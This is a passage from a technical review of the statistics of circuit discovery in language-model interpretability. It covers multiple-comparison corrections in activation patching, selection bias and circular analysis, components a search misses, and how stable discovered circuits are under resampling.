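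The argument against strict correction in patching starts from the fact that effects are very uneven. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched heads one at a time and found that most had little or no effect, while a handful in the middle layers had a large one. In the data of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the strongest head is about 43 standard errors from zero, so any correction would keep it. The argument also relies on the fact that an exploratory sweep is used only to choose what to study next. Later experiments will expose the false leads, but a weak component discarded by a strict correction may be real and never be looked at again.

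Using a minimum effect size instead of a correction works only when standard errors are small compared with that minimum. Suppose each cell's effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a researcher uses 20 prompts, so that the standard error is 0.11. If none of 180 independent cells had any effect, the largest average would still typically be about 0.32 logits in absolute value, and about 67 cells would exceed a minimum of 0.1. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.016 and practically none would. A fixed minimum can therefore replace a correction only if it is at least about 3.6 standard errors, which is the Bonferroni threshold for 180 tests at the 5% level.

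The claim that later experiments will catch the errors also depends on those experiments using new prompts, as a two-stage search does. If a sweep only produces a shortlist for the second stage, ranking cells by effect size without a correction is reasonable, and the second stage needs to correct only for the shortlisted cells. For a shortlist of five, Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.01 or less for each cell. If a paper presents the heatmap itself as evidence that particular cells matter, it needs to correct for the full grid. Max-statistic intervals are a good default for that purpose, because they show the size of each effect and account for the number of cells.

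## Effects inflated by selection and components missed by the search

A sweep that ranks components by effect size favours those whose estimates happen to be too high. If a researcher selects components and reports their effects from the same prompts, the reported effects are therefore too large on average. Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false positives but does not change the estimates. Missed components are harder to notice than inflated effects because they never appear in the results.

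### The largest of 144 noisy estimates

Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small had the same true mean effect of 0.10 logits, and a researcher measured each of them on 25 prompt pairs. If the effects on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, each head's average has a standard error of 0.10. The largest of 144 independent, bell-shaped estimates lies on average 2.64 standard errors above the true value:

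expected maximum = 0.10 + 2.64 × 0.10 ≈ 0.36.

The winning head's estimated effect would be more than three times its real effect of 0.10, and the top five heads' estimates would average 0.32. The 95% confidence interval around the winner's estimate would contain 0.10 in only about 3% of experiments (0.975¹⁴⁴), because that requires none of the 144 estimates to be more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

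The bias shrinks with the standard error, so with 2,500 pairs the largest estimate would average 0.13. The bias also matters less when the heads' true effects differ. The strongest head in the data of Vaidvanathan and colleagues is about 43 standard errors from zero, so even a bias of 2.64 standard errors would be 6% of its effect.

Selecting heads by significance also inflates their estimated effects. A single test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a head whose true effect is 2.8 standard errors. When the head passes that test, its estimate averages 3.15 standard errors, 12% too high. With a Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads, it passes only 22% of the time, and its estimate then averages 4.15 standard errors, 48% too high. With too few prompts, a strict correction therefore misses most heads with effects of this size and overestimates the effects of the rest. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big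 Correlations in Little Studies*, blamed the same combination of small samples and strict thresholds for inflated results in brain imaging.

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Yarkoni was responding to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Brain scans measure activity at tens of thousands of small locations, called voxels. Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and personal traits. Based on the reliability of both measurements, they expected correlations of at most about 0.74, but many were higher. Of the 53 research teams that explained their methods, 28 had picked voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. This procedure produces high correlations even from pure noise. To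 illustrate this, Vul and colleagues searched 3,315 stocks for ones that tracked the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days, and found a set with an average correlation of −0.87.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals. They don't conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers are wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

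One of their simulations shows how selection can create a false difference between conditions. The simulated brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by testing A against D, with a proper family-wise correction, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to pass the first test. The same can happen when a researcher picks heads by their effect on a copying task and then claims that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic. In the example with 144 equal heads, the selected head would average 0.36 on the task used to select it and 0.10 on the other.

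Researchers in the field disagreed about how much this matters. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte and four others answered the same questions separately. Edward Vul called circular estimates meaningless for inference. Martin Lindquist considered them less of a problem when the goal is only to detect an effect. Thomas Nichols noted that the bias vanishes as the true effect grows, and that scanning a second group of people just to estimate the effect's size is often too expensive. This last objection is weak for patching, because measuring one head on 25 more pairs takes 25 patched runs plus the unpatched ones.

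### Circuits scored on their discovery prompts

A circuit built from the highest-scoring components has the same bias. If effects were additive, the top five heads in the example would together contribute 1.6 logits on the prompts used to select them and 0.5 on new ones. Effects in real models are not additive, so the gap could be larger or smaller. Methods that train thousands of edge switches at once, such as Edge Pruning, can overfit the discovery prompts even more.

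Scoring the circuit on separate prompts removes this bias, but only if those prompts play no part in choosing the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that researchers usually rank edges on a discovery set, then take the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on the held-out test set. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly removes the 500 discovery examples from its validation set, then reports the smallest saved circuit whose validation faithfulness reaches 0.85. Some bias remains because the reported score had to pass a threshold. It is probably small, since circuits of neighbouring sizes tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, but scoring the chosen circuit on a third set of prompts would remove it.

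*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses such a third set. It runs each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, compares the resulting circuits on validation prompts, and measures their performance on test prompts. The circuit with better validation faithfulness sometimes performed worse on the test prompts. In one group of such cases, choosing the circuit by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Keeping the sets separate reveals these losses but doesn't make faithfulness a better guide to which circuit to choose.

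CircuitKIT also evaluates circuits on separate prompts. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit's error as an average over D, which is also their symbol for the discovery dataset, so their definition does not require new prompts. An optimistic average error matters less for their main subject, which is how much circuits vary. Dropping outliers can also bring the bias back. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts this as circular analysis when the rule for dropping them depends on the result, for example when a researcher removes the prompts on which a circuit performs badly.

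### Four remedies and what they cost

The researcher can use separate prompts, selecting components on one set and measuring their effects on another, as in a two-stage search. If only 100 pairs are available, splitting them into halves of 50 raises the standard error in both stages by 41% compared with using all 100 in each. The increase is small when templates or a generator can supply more prompts.

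In **cross-fitting**, the researcher splits the prompts into, for example, five parts, selects the best head on four of them, measures its effect on the fifth, and rotates until every part has been used for measurement. The average of the five measurements therefore uses all the prompts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that each round must repeat the selection from scratch. With exact patching, this needs no further model runs if the effects on every prompt pair are stored, but circuit discovery may have to run five times. Different rounds may select different heads, in which case the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not the effect of one named head.

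**Shrinkage.** This method pulls each estimate towards the average of all heads:

corrected effect = m + B × (estimate − m), with B = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here m is the average over heads, SE is the standard error of one estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true effects, which the researcher can estimate by subtracting SE² from the variance of the observed averages. In the example with equal heads, τ² is close to zero, so every estimate shrinks to about 0.10, the correct value. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2, B would be 0.8 and an estimate of 0.90 would become 0.74. Shrinkage needs no extra prompts, but this formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. In patching, a few heads usually have large effects and most have almost none, so the formula would shrink the strong heads too much and the weak ones too little. For brain imaging, Lindquist recommends a mixture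 model, which can treat strong and weak locations as separate groups.

**Selective inference** calculates how an estimate would be distributed given that it passed the selection. In the Bonferroni example, a true effect of 2.8 standard errors gives an average estimate of 4.15 among the experiments where the head passes. The method reverses this, correcting an estimate of 4.15 to 2.8. The correction is much larger near the threshold of 3.58, where an estimate of 3.7 falls to about 0.5. The researcher must be able to state the selection rule exactly, which is impossible if they chose heads by looking at a heatmap.

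Estimating the selected components' effects again on new prompts is the best default for patching, since it requires no model of the effects or of the selection. The other remedies are more useful when the prompts come from a small natural dataset.

### New names in old templates

Many held-out sets consist of the discovery templates with new names and objects. Whether this is enough depends on how general the claim is. A head may rank highest in the sweep because it happens to matter more in those templates than in English generally, and changing only the names and objects won't remove that advantage.

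The two parts of the sampling error show how much of the bias remains. With 100 prompts from five templates and a within-template correlation of 0.3, the variance of a head's average is

σ² × (0.3/5 + 0.7/100) = σ² × (0.060 + 0.007).

The templates contribute 90% of it. If the winning head's average is 0.34 logits too high as an estimate for wordings in general, re-estimating it with new names removes only about 0.04 of the excess, while new templates remove all of it. Nichols similarly points out that two brain-scanning sessions with the same people are not independent data for a claim about people in general, because each person's peculiarities appear in both.

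Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits found on one kind of prompt also work on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, with 600 discovery prompts and 200 held-out prompts for each variant. In 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested each variant's circuit on the other variant. A circuit failed to transfer if it fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than bootstrap noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

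A circuit for recalling which object is in which box had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question concerned the first object in the list, but only 0.27 when it concerned the eighth. Testing the circuit only on its own variant would have given just the 0.93. Some of these changes go well beyond rewording, so the results probably exaggerate how much a circuit would lose on new templates for the same task. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

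### Exploratory and confirmatory patching

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, a researcher patches components one at a time to find out which are involved in a behaviour. In confirmatory patching, the researcher already has a proposed circuit, patches everything outside it at once, and checks that the behaviour survives. They recommend narrow changes between the clean and corrupted prompts for exploration, because these help show what each component tracks. Confirmation needs a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

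Selection bias makes new prompts necessary at the confirmatory stage. The researcher should fix the circuit, the metric and the pass mark before running the model on those prompts. If the circuit fails and the researcher revises it, the prompts become exploratory, and the revised circuit needs to be tested on another new set.

High faithfulness on a broad set of held-out prompts can confirm that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and the box task. On held-out prompts, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for boxes, at least as high as for circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in at least one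 of them, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

### Why a search misses components

The simplest reason a search misses a component is low power. The head with a true effect of 2.8 standard errors fails the Bonferroni test in 78% of experiments. More prompts would fix this, but not the other causes.

Effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio,

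1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|,

which is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.1, the average is only 0.06 and the ratio is 0.90. They found frequent cancellation on the indirect-object task. Reporting the ratio next to the mean effect would show which small averages hide large effects on single prompts.

Attribution patching adds two more failures, one of which affects the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a head gives to each position. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one position, a tiny change in a key makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though swapping in the corrupted key might move the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps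 after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the two are 1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 reduces the estimated total to 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks the cancellation, and averaging the absolute estimates over layers. It takes one extra backward pass per layer. It helps less over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP*.

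Backup components reduce the measured effect of patching the heads they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% to measure. If the spread across prompts stays the same, detecting that 30% takes about 11 times as many prompts as detecting the full effect. To find the backup head, the researcher may have to patch it and the main heads at the same time.

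### A statistical bound on what the search missed

Checking the top of an attribution ranking with exact patching exposes false positives, but a component that the approximation wrongly ranks near the bottom never gets checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic that puts an upper limit on the effect of any component left out:

1. Rank all components by AtP* and set aside the top K, which exact patching can check one by one.
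2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, as in the method for estimating many effects at once, including each component with probability p.
3. After m runs, let d be a component's estimated effect, the difference in average total effect between runs with and without it.
4. For a chosen size θ, test the null hypothesis that the component's true mean effect is at least θ in absolute value.
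5. Take the largest p-value among all remaining components. If it is below 0.01, conclude with 99% confidence that none of them has an effect as large as θ.
6. Find the smallest θ for which this works. That value is the upper bound.

The null hypothesis is the reverse of the usual one, because here the researcher wants to rule out a large effect. The test is a one-sided Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test for two groups with different sizes and spreads:

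t = (θ − |d|) / SE, with SE = √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋).

The n₊ runs that patched the component have a standard deviation of s₊, and the n₋ other runs have a standard deviation of s₋. Solving for θ gives the bound directly:

bound = the largest value of |d| + t_crit × SE among the remaining components,

where t_crit is about 2.33 for 99% confidence and many runs. The appendix of the paper asks for the largest θ that passes, but this must be a slip, since every θ above the bound passes too.

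No correction for the number of components is necessary. If a component has an effect of θ or more, its p-value falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and the largest p-value is at least as large as that one. The number of components still matters, because among thousands, some will have a large d by chance.

For example, suppose 5,000 components remain, p is 0.03, and the total effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. After 10,000 runs, each component has appeared in about 300, and SE is about 0.012. Even if no component has an effect, the largest |d| will be around 0.045, so the bound is about 0.07. Four times as many runs would halve the bound. Patching each of the 5,000 components individually on 100 prompt pairs would take 500,000 runs.

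The bound's most important assumption is again that effects are roughly additive. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the expected value of d is the true effect plus p times the sum of the component's interactions with all others. With p = 0.03 and interactions that sum to −3 logits, a true effect of 0.10 would look like 0.01, and the bound could be too low. A smaller p reduces this bias but puts each component in fewer runs. Kramár and colleagues used p = 0.01 or 0.03 in their experiments on finding large components by random subsets because larger values worked worse.

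The t-test also assumes that the total effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection but suggested that a bootstrap may be more reliable.

Even when these assumptions hold, the bound covers only the mean effect of patching a component alone. It therefore misses components whose positive and negative effects cancel, and pairs of heads that back each other up. If patching both heads has an effect of −1 logit but patching either alone has none, d is only about −0.03 for each head when p is 0.03.

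Kramár and colleagues tested the diagnostic on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. They plot the bounds at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9% but don't report their numerical values. In one example with a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed component fairly early. In another, with a distribution of prompt pairs, no large component was missing, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The diagnostic took much less compute in that example than checking 1,024 components on every pair. However, these distributions were narrow. The indirect-object one had 120 pairs built from six names and a single template.

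They recommend the diagnostic to researchers who need confidence that nothing large is missing, but few seem to have used it since. Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the approximation error instead. Zhang and Wang flag components for which the gradient looks unreliable and add a second-order correction. Their method flagged between 7% and 19% of components in three models and cut the median error by 10% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues found that a few components account for most of the error, so they measure a limited number exactly on each prompt and use the observed errors to correct the rest. Better estimates make a missed component less likely, but they do not by themselves limit how large a missed effect could be.

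## How much a discovered circuit changes when the prompts are resampled

A circuit-discovery method turns thousands of estimated edge scores into a list of edges. Running the same method on another sample of prompts from the same population will usually produce a different list, so a single published circuit doesn't show which edges would appear again.

### Why a list of edges is harder to bound than a mean

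Suppose a method keeps every edge whose average effect is at least 0.10 logits, and that each average has a standard error of 0.02. Two datasets might give these invented results:

| Edge | True mean effect | Average, dataset 1 | Average, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

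The averages differ by at most 0.04 between the datasets, which is ordinary sampling error, but the first dataset gives a circuit with edges A, B, C and D, and the second gives one with A, B and E. A confidence interval works for a mean because a slightly wrong estimate is still close to the truth. But an edge is either in the circuit or not, so a small error in its score either leaves the circuit unchanged or adds or removes the edge.

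If the errors are normally distributed, the method selects A and B almost every time, C in 69% of datasets, D in 50% and E in 16%. With four times as many prompts, C would rise to 84% and E would fall to 2%. D would stay at 50% with any number of prompts, because its true mean equals the cutoff. Because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, many can lie close to whatever cutoff the researcher picks.

Discovery methods can also amplify these changes. The greedy method that Wu and colleagues use removes edges that are no longer connected to the rest of the circuit, so dropping one edge may remove others whose scores barely changed.

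### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two circuits. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The two circuits above share two edges, A and B, out of five in total, so their Jaccard index is 2/5 = 0.4.

When two circuits of the same size partly overlap, the index is lower than the share of edges they have in common. An index of 0.8 means they share 89% of their edges, and an index of 0.5 means they share 67%. Two random circuits of k edges each, drawn from a model with N edges, have an expected index of about k/(2N − k), which *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses as a baseline. For circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, this baseline is 0.003.

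With more than two circuits, researchers average the index over all pairs. A hundred circuits give 4,950 pairs, but each circuit appears in 99 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Mahale therefore resamples the analyses that produced the circuits, not the pairs, to calculate bootstrap intervals.

### Circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery with EAP-IG on three tasks: indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. They also ran it on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

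The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 with bootstrap datasets, 0.790 with fresh datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. These averages don't cover the same tasks, however, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple. The appendix has separate figures for eight of the nine combinations, leaving out GPT-2 small on Greater-Than:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
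|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
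| **Average of the first five rows** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.80** |

The bootstrap average falls to 0.43 on the five combinations that all three methods cover, so the gap is larger than in the published averages. The agreement task had raised the bootstrap figure, partly through a perfect score for GPT-2 small, whose circuit for that task consists of a single edge.

The missing task also distorts another comparison in the paper. Méloux and colleagues report the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. It averages 0.300 for fresh datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases, so circuits found on paraphrases appear to have half the error. On the five combinations shared by both, the averages are 0.16 and 0.15.

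Changing the estimator and settings can alter a circuit even more than changing the prompts. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, the circuit from one EAP-IG variant had an overlap of only 0.086 with the study's reference circuit, and a few other comparisons had even lower overlap.

### Why the bootstrap looks worse than fresh data

Méloux and colleagues conclude that specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because fresh datasets also contain sampling noise.

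A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. Even so, the averages of two bootstrap datasets differ about as much as the averages of two fresh datasets of the same size.

Circuits made from the highest-scoring edges should overlap more between two bootstrap datasets than between two fresh ones. Each edge's score is its true mean plus an error. Two fresh datasets have separate errors, whereas two bootstrap datasets share the original dataset's error, and each adds a new one. If true means vary across edges as much as the errors do, the correlation between edge scores is 0.5 for two fresh datasets and 0.67 for two bootstrap datasets.

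The bootstrap also tends to understate how unstable the selection of a borderline edge is. An edge exactly at the cutoff, like D, enters the circuit for half of all fresh datasets, so two of these circuits agree about it half the time. Under the bootstrap, how often D is selected depends on where its average in the original dataset fell relative to the cutoff, and any frequency from 0% to 100% is equally likely. On average, two bootstrap circuits then agree about D two-thirds of the time.

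The more likely explanation is that the datasets differ in size or content. The setup description doesn't give dataset sizes, but smaller datasets in the bootstrap experiment would lower its overlap. The circuit errors also suggest that the datasets differ, because resampling alone is unlikely to change them this much. On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits give a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with fresh datasets. For GPT-2 small, the error falls from 11% to 3% with fresh datasets, but the KL divergence between circuit and model is almost 40 times as high.

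Isolating the effect of the bootstrap would require generating many datasets of the same size from the same templates, comparing the circuits found on them, and then bootstrapping one of those datasets. Until someone does this, 0.561 and 0.790 are best treated as results from two different experiments. Both still show that a circuit found on one dataset can contain many edges that would not be found on another.

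### The suggested minimum of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index under the bootstrap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations in their own bootstrap experiment, only GPT-2 small on agreement passes, and its circuit has one edge.

That case shows how much the index depends on circuit size. A one-edge circuit can score only 0 or 1. In a circuit of seven edges, the size EAP-IG found for Llama on the indirect-object task, replacing one edge lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the minimum. Replacing two edges in a circuit of 20 lowers it only to 0.82. Large circuits also overlap by chance. Two random circuits of 6,000 edges in GPT-2 small have an expected index of 0.10, and the index reaches 1 if both circuits include the whole model.

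The index is also low when two circuits differ greatly in size, even if the larger contains the smaller. In one comparison of settings, a circuit with 448 edges had an index of 0.016 with a circuit of seven edges. Since 7/448 is about 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) addresses this by also reporting the share of the smaller circuit contained in the larger one and the ratio of the index to its chance value. For circuits from different random seeds on the indirect-object task, the median index was only 0.53, but the median containment was 0.93 and the index was 205 times its chance value. Two circuits of 100 and 169 edges that share 93 edges would have about the same index and containment. This pattern suggests that the runs find the same main edges but differ in how many edges they include.

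The index also gives every edge the same weight, so losing the most important edge lowers it no more than losing one that barely passed the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. One possible measure adds up the smaller of each edge's two scores and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For edges A to E above, this gives 0.69/0.82 = 0.84 instead of 0.4, because the scores changed little.

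Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cutoff by keeping the scores of all edges and comparing them with a rank correlation. Sun used this to compare 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges, but the same measure would work for resampled prompts. However, if most edges have almost no effect, their order is mostly noise, and they can outweigh the few important edges in the correlation.

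Finally, a circuit can be stable without being faithful to the model. Llama's agreement circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 on fresh datasets, but they gave a different answer from the model on 77% of prompts. A method that returned the same arbitrary edges every time would have an index of 1. Any minimum for the Jaccard index therefore needs to be paired with a minimum for faithfulness.

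### A scoring rule that reduces the variation

Some of the instability comes from the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues propose a scoring rule called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching) and compare it with EAP-IG.

EAP-IG and CEAP both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and record the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step and adds the products. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 0.1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0.9. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and CEAP gives 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2. CEAP comes closer to the actual change in the output because it applies the large gradient only to the change that occurred in that step.

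Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching does. EAP-IG can rank them differently. In their counterexample, patching one branch changes the output by 2/3 and patching the other changes it by 1, but EAP-IG scores the first branch 11% higher. The proof doesn't guarantee that CEAP gets the order right in real models, because they aren't simple sums of branches.

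To measure stability, they found a circuit of each size on each of their four sets of 1,000 prompts, which were drawn without replacement. This gave six pairs of circuits to compare at each size. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, using each template separately. The Jaccard index between paired circuits was generally at least as high with CEAP as with EAP-IG, but CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

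So a better scoring rule can make circuits more repeatable without more prompts. But the six pairs come from only four circuits, and running the templates separately removes one of the main sources of variation. The results therefore don't show how stable a CEAP circuit would be on a dataset of mixed templates.

### Circuits that depend on the template

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues examined that variation by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different templates. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks they plotted.

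This doesn't necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and a dataset that mixes templates gives a blend of the templates' circuits. Their paraphrasing experiment also left out agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between groups.

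In one case, a circuit from one template had the opposite of its intended effect on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and", where a plural verb should follow, and applied it to "The teachers the parent", for which they also count a plural verb as correct. On the second prompt, the full model gives plural verbs 12 percentage points more probability than singular ones, and the prompt's own circuit gives them 7 points more. With the first prompt's circuit, singular verbs were 22 points more probable. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, giving plural verbs a 26-point advantage, compared with 35 in the full model.

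Training models with mostly zero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, did not make circuits consistent across templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits from different templates had an average overlap index of 0.31 to 0.34 in models with sparse weights and about 0.37 in ordinary ones. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. The models may therefore have been reusing the same components for unrelated tasks.

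Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since there is no limit to the number of templates. Their evidence covers only a few tasks and fairly small models. Redrawing individual prompts from a mixed dataset keeps the share of each template almost constant, so the circuits can look stable even if a new template would need different edges. To support a claim about wordings in general, researchers have to resample whole templates, just as they do for a single patching effect.

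### Different edges that do the same job

Two circuits with a low Jaccard index share few edges, but they may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They varied how common the words were but kept the format fixed. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under four levels of word frequency and a control condition. Three independent draws of prompts for each condition gave 75 circuits.

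Circuits from different draws of prompts with the same word frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. In the largest, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three draws. Circuits were still nearly as accurate or slightly more accurate on prompts from another draw, with 0.990 to 1.017 times their accuracy on their own draw.

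The edges found for only one level of word frequency were not specialised to that level either. By themselves, they achieved an accuracy of zero. When added to the edges shared by all five conditions, they improved accuracy on other word frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency they were found for. In all models but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

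Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Separate experiments confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and transferring them reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers.

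This is strong evidence that a circuit can change a lot between samples while its accuracy stays the same. It is less certain whether the circuits do the same thing on each prompt. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their accuracies were roughly 88% to 96%, so agreement would be about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The circuits seem to be equally accurate but to fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between word frequencies and found them interchangeable, but they used the full model, so this didn't test the circuits.

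Mahale found much less agreement between circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the discovery method, the corruption, the metric and other settings, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. The circuits' behaviour agreed in about 60% of comparisons, which was hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.015). However, about a third of the circuits had only ten edges, so many may not have performed the task well, whereas nearly all the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

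Mahale's results also suggest that resampling the prompts accounts for little of the disagreement between circuits. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The statements differed in 73.2% of circuit pairs. This barely changed, to 73.1%, when both circuits came from the same sampled prompts, but fell to 59.4% when both used the same evaluation metric. A high bootstrap Jaccard index therefore supports a claim about only one discovery procedure, and a researcher using different settings may still find a different circuit.

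For some purposes the exact edges may not matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to construct vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Circuits from two resampled datasets had an index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another, but the resulting vectors were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The method averages over many features, so replacing a few edges has little effect. A paper that interprets the role of each edge can't rely on this averaging.

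### Reporting how often each edge appears

A researcher can publish the share of resamples in which each edge appears, rather than publishing a single circuit. This takes no more computation than the Jaccard index and shows which edges cause the disagreement. If ten edges always appear and another ten appear half the time, two circuits share an average of 12.5 edges out of 17.5 that appear in at least one of them, for an index of about 0.71. The frequencies would show that half of the edges appear in every resample.

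Méloux and colleagues report how often each edge appears across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, although these circuits come from different settings as well as different data. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. They report seven edges above 80%, but their table lists only four.

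*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, sorts edges into stable (above 90%), borderline (50% to 90%) and unstable (below 50%). It also finds 20 circuits per image class at each of several sample sizes from 8 to 128 examples and plots the average Jaccard index against sample size. If the curve levels off well below 1, more data would not help, and the researcher needs a better scoring rule or a different cutoff, or has to accept that many edges are nearly tied.

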